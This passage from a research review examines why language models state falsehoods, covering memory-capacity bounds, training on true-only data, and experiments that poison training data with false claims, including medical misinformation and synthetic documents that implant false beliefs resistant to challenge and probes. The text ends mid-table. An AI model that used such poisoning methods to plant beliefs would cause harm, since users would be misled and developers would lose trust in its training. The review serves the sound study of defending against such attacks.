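The second term covers the questions whose answers the learner never saw, where it can only guess. The first covers those it did see. Here δ(r) is the smallest possible share of errors when the learner has r bits for each answer. It is zero if r is at least log2 K. If r is smaller, it is the solution δ of

r = log2 K − h(δ) − δ log2(K − 1).

This bound favours the learner, because it doesn't count the memory needed to remember which questions it has seen.

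In one numerical example, a learner with 160 bits of memory has to answer 5,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. Storing one answer exactly takes 3.32 bits, so the learner has room for 48. If its training data contains only 50 answers, it can get as few as about 1% of them wrong. If the data contains all 5,000 and the learner spreads its memory evenly over them, it gets at least 83% wrong.

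If the learner stored 48 answers exactly and guessed the others, it would get only about 11% of all the questions right, compared with 17% if it spread its memory as efficiently as possible. As in Guo and Li's result, the learner scores better by remembering everything vaguely than by remembering a few answers exactly. If it could abstain, it could avoid errors by answering only the 48 questions it is sure of, but it would then give 48 right answers instead of about 845.

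Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models by teaching them made-up names, each paired with a random digit. They used LoRA again and varied its rank, which determines how many parameters it adds. The table gives the error rates of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on pairs it had seen in training:

| Pairs taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
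| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

With the most pairs and the lowest rank, the model's error rate on facts it had seen 20 times was barely below the 90% expected from guessing. Three other models showed the same rise in errors at rank 16. After learning 8,192 pairs, one of them, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, got 33% of questions wrong when asked directly and 57% wrong when the questions were reworded.

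It is less clear that the added parameters were full. An exact record of 8,192 digits takes about 27,000 bits. Guo and Li's fine-tuned model stored about 34,000 bits in a smaller set of added parameters after 80 passes through the data. Qwen3-8B had only 10 passes, so some of its errors may come from too little training. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a rough stand-in for memory and acknowledge that the training procedure also affects how much a model can store.

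### Rules and facts share the same memory

Real knowledge has more structure than random digits. Wang and colleagues also tested questions whose answers followed from a smaller number of facts, so a model that learned the rule didn't have to store each answer. When 8,192 questions depended on 820 facts, the error rate was 9%, compared with 45% when every answer was independent.

The rules also take up memory. Xu and colleagues divide the information that a model keeps about its training data into the rules, the facts that don't follow from any rule, and a record of which examples were in the training set. If total memory is fixed, the memory used for the rules and the record is not available for the facts. A model can therefore learn every rule, generalise well and still accept false claims about facts that no rule determines.

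They tested this on small transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters. The training data contained basic facts (Alice's father is Bob, and Bob's mother is Carol) and facts that follow from them by a rule (Carol is Alice's grandmother). They kept the number of facts constant and varied the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. With more rules, models of the same size generally accepted more false versions of the basic facts. Larger models accepted fewer.

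The experiment supports the idea of competition only loosely, since Xu and colleagues didn't measure how much memory the rules used. They also counted errors at a threshold low enough to accept every true fact. One badly learned fact could therefore lower the threshold for all the others and increase the error count.

Xu and colleagues also cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed random facts with a more complex source of text. The share of each source affected how the model divided its capacity between them, and a small change in the mixture could shift that division abruptly.

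### Removing text to make room

These results give a reason to remove text whether it is true or false. Suppose a model has room for 4 bits per fact and accepts every fact. It must then also accept at least 6% of non-facts. If its developer removes half of the facts without reducing the memory, each remaining fact gets 8 bits, and the minimum falls to 0.4%. The model no longer stores the removed facts, but it will reject nearly all claims about them rather than wrongly accept them.

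Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) studied this kind of pruning in *Cram Less to Fit More*. According to Xu and colleagues, Ye's team measured how much information models hold about facts, related that amount to the models' accuracy, and showed that removing training data can help a model use its limited memory better.

A false statement in the training data takes up memory just as a true one does. If 5% of the stored statements are false and the developer removes them, the budget for each remaining statement rises from 4 bits to 4.2, and the minimum share of non-facts that the model accepts falls only from 6.3% to 5.4%. Deleting extra copies of a rumour frees no memory in this calculation as long as one copy remains, because the budget depends on the number of different statements, not the amount of text. Unless falsehoods make up a large share of what the model stores, the developer would free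 more memory by also removing true facts that nobody is likely to ask about. The developer could also move those facts to a database that the model can search, where they take up none of its parameters.

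## Experiments that train models on true statements only

The proofs above concern idealised learners, but several research groups have trained real networks only on correct statements and counted the false ones the models still produced. Nobody can verify a corpus the size of the web, so the training data consist mostly of database entries or invented biographies. With these data, the researchers know exactly which facts a model has seen, so they can rule out copying of false training statements as a cause of errors. They can also distinguish facts that were missing from the training data from facts that the model stored badly.

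### Facts that were in the training data

*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest of these experiments. The team took its data from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of subject, predicate and object. A triplet might read "*Abbey Road*, track, Come Together". They turned the triplets into short strings and trained transformers from scratch to predict them token by token, as in ordinary pretraining. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a predicate and counted the object it wrote as an error if the graph didn't list it for that pair. A model that repeated a mistake in the graph was therefore marked correct, so such mistakes can't explain the errors.

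The five models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Each triplet appeared once in every pass through the data. The last two columns of this table estimate the memory available per fact, using the earlier figure of 2 bits per parameter:

| Share of the graph | Facts | Most passes | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
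| 1% | 6.5 million | 200 | 1 bit | 500 bits |
| 10% | 65 million | 20 | 0.1 bits | 50 bits |
| 100% | 556 million | 2 | 0.01 bits | 6 bits |

Even on the 1% dataset, the largest and longest-trained model was wrong about roughly 5% of the facts it had seen. Much of this error came from random sampling. At temperature 1, the usual setting, a model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. The error rate fell to about 1.5% at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the remaining errors, since the model had room for about 500 bits per fact.

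Getting this far was expensive. A model needed at least 20 passes through the data to come close to its lowest error rate, whereas developers usually make one pass or a few over web text. To get 5% or less of the seen facts wrong, it also had to be about ten times as large as the size usually considered the best use of computing power for that amount of data. (That standard comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which measured how well models predict ordinary text.)

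Adding more true facts made the models less accurate on the facts they had seen. With the same model size and number of passes, error rates on seen facts were higher for the 10% dataset than for the 1% dataset. Each fact still appeared equally often, so the cause wasn't fewer repetitions per fact. On ordinary text, more data normally improves a model's predictions. Hron and colleagues attribute the difference to web text repeating itself, whereas every new triplet is another fact to memorise. Ye and colleagues, in *Cram Less to Fit More*, similarly found that when the facts contain more information than a model can hold, accuracy falls below what the model's capacity would allow. The shortfall was larger when some facts were much more frequent than others.

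Results are cleaner when the set of facts is small. Xu and colleagues also trained models only on true statements, using abstract symbols linked by rules in the way that family relations link people. The models had about 25,000 basic facts to learn. Even when the threshold for accepting a statement was low enough to accept every true basic fact, sufficiently large models accepted no false versions of those facts. So training on true statements can produce a model that separates the facts it has seen from false alternatives, if the model is large enough for the number of facts and rules.

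### Facts that were missing

Hron and colleagues also held back 19,311 facts. They split the data by subject, so a model couldn't work out a person's age from a date of birth in the training set. Every model got at least half of the held-back facts wrong. Many of these were things like birth dates and the names of tracks on an album, which a model couldn't infer from the rest of the data. Past some point, more passes over the training data reduced errors on seen facts but increased them on unseen ones.

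The result was different when the missing facts followed from known ones. Xu and colleagues withheld some facts that their models could derive by a rule from other facts in the training data. The larger models got nearly all of the withheld facts right. The 50% rate is therefore specific to this mixture of facts from the Knowledge Graph, and a dataset with more structure would give a lower rate.

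When it has no information, the calibrated birthday model in the proofs spreads its probability evenly over all the dates. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) tested whether a trained network does anything similar. They invented about 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six details: birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current city. They generated biographies by putting these details into varied sentences in random order. Their standard model, a transformer with 44 million parameters, saw about 32 differently worded biographies of each person. They tested it on each person using sentence patterns it hadn't seen with that person's name, so it couldn't succeed by reciting a sentence.

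The model learned in three stages. It first learned which values each kind of detail can take, for example that birthplaces come from a list of 800 cities. Its performance then stopped improving for a while, at the best level possible using these lists without information about any individual. Finally, it began to connect people with their details. The length of the middle stage grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

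During that stage the network was learning attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier word influences a prediction. To predict a birthplace, for example, it has to pass information from the person's name to the position where the city comes next. When Zucchet and colleagues retrained the model from the start but imposed the attention patterns of a model that had already completed the middle stage, the delay disappeared.

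They then tested the model on about 16,000 people who had never appeared in training. Until the end of the middle stage, its answers about these people matched those of the ideal ignorant model. But as soon as it began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about the people who weren't in it.

Confident guesses about people absent from the training data produce a higher loss than even guesses. A model that gives each of 800 cities the same probability has a loss of ln 800, or about 6.7. If it instead gives 90% to one arbitrary city and divides the rest evenly among the others, its average loss is about 9.0. Zucchet and colleagues measured a loss on unfamiliar people above the level for even guessing, so the model was favoring some cities over others. It was still less confident about these people than about those in its training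 data, so its confidence gave some indication of which answers to trust.

This behaviour departs from the calibration that the proofs assume but still produces errors, like the birthday model that always gives one arbitrary date. The miscalibration may arise because, after the first few passes, every name in training had already appeared, so the training never penalised confidence about a new name. New names keep appearing in a web corpus, which might make a model less confident about unfamiliar names, but Zucchet and colleagues report that gradually adding people during training made little difference to these measurements.

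### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's bound links the error rate of a calibrated model to the share of training statements that occur exactly once. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this link in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by varying that share. They started with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. They sampled 10,000 statements for each model, with some films repeated many times in some samples and few repeats in others. Each model then generated 10,000 statements.

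The share of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of training statements that occurred only once, from about 0% when none did to about 50% when all did. This slope of about one half is compatible with the bound, which has the form "share of single occurrences minus miscalibration", because miscalibration rose too. But Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide and don't check it strictly.

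The experiment supports the predicted direction better than it supports the predicted cause. A bigram model can produce a false statement by joining parts of two true ones. If the data include Timothée Chalamet with Zendaya in *Dune: Part Two*, and Tom Holland with Zendaya in a Spider-Man film, the model can put Chalamet in the Spider-Man film, because after "Zendaya" it has forgotten whom it started with. This error comes from the weakness of the model, much like those of the trigram model described earlier. There is also a confound in the sampling. With 10,000 statements in total, a sample without repeats contains 10,000 different facts, while one in which every fact occurs at least twice contains 5,000 at most. The models with more single occurrences therefore also had more to learn, and Hron and colleagues found that this alone increases errors. (Miao and Kearns report that trigram models,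 which memorise better, made fewer errors but showed the same pattern.)

They repeated the test by fine-tuning four pretrained transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained with lower shares again made fewer false statements and learned faster, though the same confound applies.

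Miao and Kearns then tried to reduce errors by making a model deliberately miscalibrated. They trained the smaller T5 model normally for two-thirds of the time, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The rate of false statements fell by about 40%, although the repeated examples contained no new information. The method worked less well in GPT-2, which is closer in architecture to current chatbots. Repetition at the end of GPT-2's training increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8% to 10%. Repetition at both stages had little or no effect in any of the four models.

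The reduction is also less useful than it seems to someone who asks a model questions, because Miao and Kearns counted false statements in text that the models wrote freely. A model can improve on this measure by writing more often about the people it describes most accurately. They think repetition works in roughly this way, by shifting probability towards statements that the model already gives a high probability. When they prompted the T5 model for particular details, it was about as accurate as before the repetition, while a model with ordinary training kept improving slowly. They also warn that a model may start to produce the repeated facts where they don't belong.

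Unequal repetition can itself cause errors. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch on synthetic data tended to output the more frequent facts in place of rarer ones. By contrast, Zucchet and colleagues found that moderate imbalance helped, because seeing a few people more often got the model through the middle stage sooner. Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone worked even better. With 128,000 people, the best model trained this way got 95% of the details right. A model's errors thus depend on how often and in what order it sees true statements, and filtering out falsehoods doesn't control either.

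### Adding true facts later

A developer might fine-tune a model on true statements to teach it facts it lacks. Zucchet and colleagues tried this with a model trained on biographies of 64,000 people, fine-tuning it on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, the model lost much of what it knew about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. It learned the new facts with further training, but more slowly than it had forgotten the old ones. Adding more new people made it forget more. Although every statement in both stages of training was correct, the second stage made the model give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly.

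Mixing the old biographies into the new data helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the model still attended to the right parts of the text. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the new facts had overwritten old ones in the feed-forward layers, which appear to store facts. They reproduced the effect in a small network with only a feed-forward layer and no attention.

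Fine-tuning worked much better on people who had already appeared in pretraining. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 of them appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model learned the details of these 8,000 well but got only about 50% of the details right for the other 120,000, each of whom had appeared about 11 times. Fine-tuning on the rarer people raised this to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse. This gives developers a reason to include a fact in pretraining, even if it appears rarely, instead of adding it afterwards.

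### How far the results apply to ordinary text

Ordinary text states important facts many times and in varied wording, and both the repetition and the variety help models learn them. Zucchet and colleagues found that their model learned facts properly only if the biographies varied in wording and in the order of the details. Hron and colleagues suspect that repetition is one reason why chatbots make fewer errors than their models did, and Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. The error rates of the DeepMind models trained on the Knowledge Graph are therefore a poor estimate for famous facts. They are more relevant to facts that appear only once or twice in a corpus, though a model trained in a single pass through the data gets fewer exposures to each of these facts than the DeepMind models had.

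The experiments also used models that are small by current standards, the largest with 1.61 billion parameters. Models trained on ordinary text recall more facts as they get larger. *Memory vs. Context?*, a 2026 comparison of 31 models, reports that the share of facts recalled correctly rose from 13% to 53% in the Pythia family as size increased from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 base models, it rose from 28% at 0.6 billion to 64% at 14 billion. The training data for these models contained false statements, so some of the wrong answers may have been copied from it. The trend with size agrees with the results on true-only data, but it can't show how many errors would have been prevented by removing the false statements.

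A direct test would train two models of the same size, one on a corpus of natural text and the other on the same corpus with every false statement removed. Nobody seems to have published such a test, probably because it would require verifying every sentence in the corpus.

### Making fewer claims and catching the errors

None of the models in these experiments could decline to answer. Hron and colleagues' models had to name an object even for a subject they had never seen, when the right response would have been "I don't know". Their error rate of 50% or more on unseen facts therefore reflects forced guessing, and training a model to abstain could lower it without changing the pretraining data.

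Reducing errors would also mean losing some correct answers, and the temperature setting gives an idea of the trade-off. Hron and colleagues had their models answer each question 16 times, then measured precision (the share of answers that were right) and recall (the share of all the right answers that appeared at least once). Lower temperatures gave higher precision and lower recall. For example, if a model is asked for tracks on *Abbey Road*, which has 17, and says "Come Together" 16 times, it makes no errors but names only one track. The fall in the error rate from 5% to 1.5% came with a loss of recall. Hron and colleagues caution that a model can easily reach a low error rate by making fewer claims, and that a model trained to refuse when uncertain may refuse too often.

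Abstention also requires some way of recognising which answers are likely to be wrong. Hron and colleagues trained a separate detector for each language model, using the model's own right and wrong answers to questions from its training data. Some detectors judged the whole statement, and others looked for the first wrong token. Some added only a new output layer to the language model, while others retrained a full copy of it, and the full copies did better. Because a detector doesn't have to preserve the model's other abilities, their performance should indicate the best that a developer could expect from teaching the model to say "I don't know" or to criticise its own answers.

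The detectors were usually right, but if a model makes errors 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Hron and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the flagged answers were wrong, and what share of the wrong answers were flagged, at every possible threshold. The largest and longest-trained models made the fewest errors, but their errors were the hardest to detect, as measured by a score that combines the two shares.

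This result follows partly from how rare the errors are. If a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and the model is wrong half the time, 94% of the flagged answers are wrong. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, only 46% are, even though the detector is just as good at telling wrong answers from right ones. The combined score used by Hron and colleagues depends on the share of flagged answers that are wrong, so it changes with the error rate, although they describe it as independent of that rate. The finding therefore doesn't establish that a larger model's errors look more like its correct answers, but a developer who uses such a detector to make a good model abstain will suppress more correct answers for each error avoided.

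## Experiments that add false statements to training data

The models in the last section made errors even though their training text contained no falsehoods. Other researchers have added known falsehoods to the training text and measured how often the model repeated them. If a model repeats a false claim only when its training text contains it, removing that text should prevent the error. How closely the output follows the training text depends largely on how much of the text about a claim is false and whether the false statements agree with one another.

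### Mathematics problems with contradictory solutions

In the mirror example, the best predictor of a contradictory corpus reproduced the proportions of conflicting statements in it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether real networks do the same. The corpus contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in another, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

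Researchers usually test such models by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution, which overstates the preference for correct answers when an error can take many forms. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions, about the average in Krestnikov's corpus, and the model doesn't remember which one it saw. If it reproduces the text's even split between correct and wrong solutions, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution is then 12 times as likely as any single wrong one, although the model is wrong half the time.

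Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the wrong ones together:

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong_i)).

The sum includes every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced. A model that reproduces the corpus's proportions scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors can take. A score above 50% means the model favours the correct solution more than its share of the text would predict.

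| Parameters | Random errors, aggregate share | Random errors, pairwise test | Consistent false rule, aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest model favoured correct solutions by 9 points, whereas the pairwise test suggests a 37-point preference. On a second corpus, made by a different program, a model of the same size had almost the same aggregate share (59.4%). The smaller models' low scores don't show a preference for errors, because small models also assign some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. Even on a related corpus with no false solutions, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for one with 86 million.

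With a consistent false rule, the models didn't favour correct solutions at any size. The scores fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, also scored about 50% on a similar test. (One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each solution, was an exception. The correct solution got 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.)

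The difference may arise because an error that follows a rule is easier to predict than a random one. In the larger models, the correct solution's share was about 55% when the errors were unpredictable, but about 44% when the error was predictable from one digit of the problem. The lower figure might also mean that these models' arithmetic predictions were less certain. The models still gave the correct solution more probability than the particular wrong one in the corpus.

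The proportion of false solutions also mattered. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Random errors had less influence relative to their number. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution still got 36% of the probability, though it made up only 20% of the text. Removing false text should therefore matter more for misconceptions that many pages state in the same way than for scattered mistakes.

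This is a single-author preprint about artificial mathematics problems and fairly small models. Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from its first version, including the claim that models discount a false system more strongly when it is more complicated. The results of the two experiments that seemed to support that claim came only from the flaw in the pairwise test.

### Facts the model already knew

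Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, so they had learned nothing earlier that contradicted a false solution. Developers also update existing models by continued pretraining, which trains an already pretrained model to predict new text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) used this method on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new text contained true and false versions of 52 well-known facts in different proportions. In the false versions, for example, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, and the fastest animal was the tiger.

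When 10% of the new text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. The rate was 27% to 33% with 50% false text and above 55% with 90% or more, reaching about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives a rate of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false text, which is too high for the lower end. A 2025 workshop abstract with the same main title, *Layer of Truth*, claimed that minimal exposure was enough to change a model's answers. The later results at 10% don't support that as a general claim.

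Another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. Of the rest, roughly 7% to 14% were false when a tenth of the text was false, and 36% to 51% when half of it was. The models therefore came close to reproducing the proportions in the new text, and their earlier knowledge did little to prevent false answers. But the new text contained only these 52 facts, repeated for up to 12,000 training steps. In an ordinary update, any one falsehood would make up a much smaller share of the text.

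Churina and colleagues measured each model's belief by subtracting the log-probability of the false answer from that of the true one. When the difference was negative, the model believed the falsehood by this measure, so it was not lying when it repeated it. The difference often hardly moved for long periods and then suddenly became negative. After some training on false text, the models could justify their new answers. One defended a wrong atomic number for helium by saying that helium has four protons. With more training, the justifications broke down into repetition, a sign that such concentrated exposure had damaged more than the targeted facts.

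### Medical misinformation in a large corpus

Churina and colleagues express the dose as a share of the text about particular facts. The same amount of text is a far smaller share of a general corpus. Alber and colleagues tested doses measured against a general corpus in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), using the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 medical topics, which appear in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text with misinformation. Models trained on the altered collections gave more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects.

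Alber and colleagues then reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training tokens. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems*, the resulting model was still more likely to generate medically harmful text. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure doesn't show how much the false text contributed, because a model trained on the original Pile would also give some incorrect medical answers.

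The dose also looks larger when compared with only the text on one topic. If the 60 topics were equally common, each would appear in less than 0.1% of the documents. False text making up 0.001% of the corpus could then be over 1% of the text on a single topic, if all of it concerned that topic. The proportion could be even higher for one specific claim, since few pages contradict an unusual medical falsehood. A developer who knows only that a corpus is 99.999% accurate therefore can't tell how accurate it is on a particular question.

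Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. TechSpot reports that the altered models performed about as well as unaltered ones on all five medical benchmarks, and that neither different prompts nor later fine-tuning on instructions solved it. Churina and colleagues similarly found little change on TruthfulQA in most of their tests. A benchmark can miss a false belief simply because it doesn't ask about it. (Their models did much worse on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, even though the abstract says that overall performance didn't suffer.)

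Alber and colleagues also tried a program that checks a model's output. It picks out medical terms in an answer and compares the statements that contain them with a knowledge graph of verified relationships between medical concepts. NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work, reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. This figure, the program's sensitivity, doesn't measure how often it flags correct statements by mistake. Unlike cleaner training data, an output check can also catch a false statement that the model invented.

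### How firmly models hold a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on a false claim only repeats it or also uses it for other things. For each of 24 false claims, they separately fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

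One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To see whether learning this claim affected other tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked the models for things like the code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Across the 24 claims, the models generally applied what they had learned, except for some of the most absurd claims.

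Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models' beliefs. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. For most types of claim, the models kept giving answers based on the falsehood, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Giving Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, more time to reason made almost no difference. Llama often abandoned a claim when challenged if it had only read the claim in its instructions, rather than being trained on it.

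Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. So whether its physics answers count as lies depends on which of these two tasks researchers use to measure its belief.

A model's internal activity might show whether it believes the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained on implanted statements in a smaller Llama model, could tell most implanted falsehoods from true statements. It failed on all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended,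 and on three of the five about earlier events. Where it succeeded, it may have detected the style of the generated documents, which wouldn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict Slocum and colleagues' results. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that when invented facts conflicted with common knowledge, models remembered them for tens of thousands of further training steps. The models forgot more mundane inventions much sooner. But a model could remember a surprising statement for a long time and still reject it under questioning. Slocum and colleagues didn't test how long their implanted beliefs would last through further pretraining. The most plausible claims they tested took hold most completely, and those would probably be the hardest for a person or program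 checking a corpus to spot.

### From a false answer to a false decision

Slocum and colleagues' tests used open-ended tasks, and another model judged the results. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used a game to measure the effect on decisions more precisely. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each target country. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of true statements.

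In the game, a program is given eight cards, each naming a city, including the true capital and the false one. It sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four of the cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program follows a fixed rule, so only the model's answers can change its choice. It still picks the true capital if one answer is wrong. Four of the questions list only one of the two capitals, and the program usually picks the false one only if the model's answers to at least three of those questions favor it.

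The first column of figures shows how often each model gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one when completing a sentence about the country. The other columns show how often the program picked the false or the true capital in the game.

| Model | Prefers false capital | False card, true training | False card, false training | Right card, true training | Right card, false training |
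|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
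| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

All eight models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time, but the false card's share of decisions rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from the game's tolerance for errors, but most of it seems to arise earlier, when the questions take a new form. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model gave the answer that fit the false one 42% of the time after training on false statements, compared with 27% to 29% after training on true ones. The models may have learned to complete a familiar sentence with the wrong city without connecting that city to the country in other contexts.

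Training on false statements also caused errors other than repeating those statements. Gemma picked the right card 26 percentage points less often after this training, but the false card accounted for only 10 of those points. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall match may be a third city. Evaluators who check only for the planted falsehood would miss such errors.

It would also miss cases where the model still gives the right answer. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But 26 of the smallest model's 63 changes from the right card to the false one came from those cases, as did 12 of the next smallest model's 18. In the smallest model, the true capital's average lead in these cases fell from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token.

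These doses are high. In the runs with the two smallest models, the training text also contained 465 true statements about each target country. False statements made up 52% of the statements about that country's capital at the lower dose and 68% at the higher one. The models' direct answers were split between true and false at 52% and almost all false at 68%. In Krestnikov's experiments, models also favored consistent false rules more often as the rules' share of the training text grew. If the same holds for real text, a developer could change a model's direct answer without finding every copy of a falsehood, though the model's decisions might still be unreliable if only a narrow majority of the text were true.

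Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair the models after false training. Further training on text that didn't mention the target countries raised the number of answers beginning with the false city from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements worked better for direct questions. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the retrained models preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time. But they picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from chance. Models that had never trained on the falsehoods reached 88.4% after the same training on true statements.

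The repaired models had largely lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions. They had not gone back to the false capitals, which accounted for only 25 of 825 decisions. When false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they would on the web, the repaired models still picked the right card 82.7% of the time. The severe damage therefore comes from one unusual arrangement, tested in three runs of a Qwen model. Still, it is a reason to remove false text before training instead of correcting the model afterwards.

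### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in the Australian state of New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action over a range of bushfire offences, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained separate versions of a small Qwen model on the posts, on corrected versions of the posts, or on neutral text. The misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They then collected 36 answers from each model version to requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

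Models trained on the misleading posts wrote that police had arrested people for arson in 15 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. The comparison with neutral text is close to a test of removal, because neutral text replaces the posts while the rest of the training stays the same. But the comparison is small, and the three training runs on misleading posts varied widely, with 2, 5 and 8 such answers out of 12 each.

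Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13, 18 or 133 people, so a search for 183 would have missed 8 of the 15. To find out whether the number or the wording of the posts led to the arrest story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied each separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to the arrest story in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave 183 but kept the accurate wording about charges never led to the arrest story, though 42% of the answers repeated the number. Correcting only the number would therefore leave the arrest story in the training data.

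The models also repeated the false number less often as training went on, but it still affected their decisions. Early on, the models trained on the misleading posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies about how many people had been charged, and by the end in only 3. Tian and Rizoiu compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, both well above the true number. The replies were on the wrong side of the threshold in 78 of 96 comparisons at first and 86 at the end. The posts caused only some of these errors, since models trained on neutral text were also wrong 68 times.

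Corrected posts reduced these errors to 48 and almost eliminated the arrest story. But in the summaries and briefings, models trained on corrected posts gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as those trained on the misleading posts (17). They often wrote that police had charged 14 people. Their training text gave the right number, so these errors were hallucinations, and removing false text would not have prevented them.

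## Experiments that filter real training corpora

To keep the bushfire posts out of a training set, a developer would have to find them among the trillions of tokens in a web corpus. Developers already discard most of the web text they collect, but they filter out things like repetition, poor writing and offensive words, so a false statement can still get through.

### What filters measure

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five existing filters to a random sample of it:

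| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text kept |
|---|---|---|
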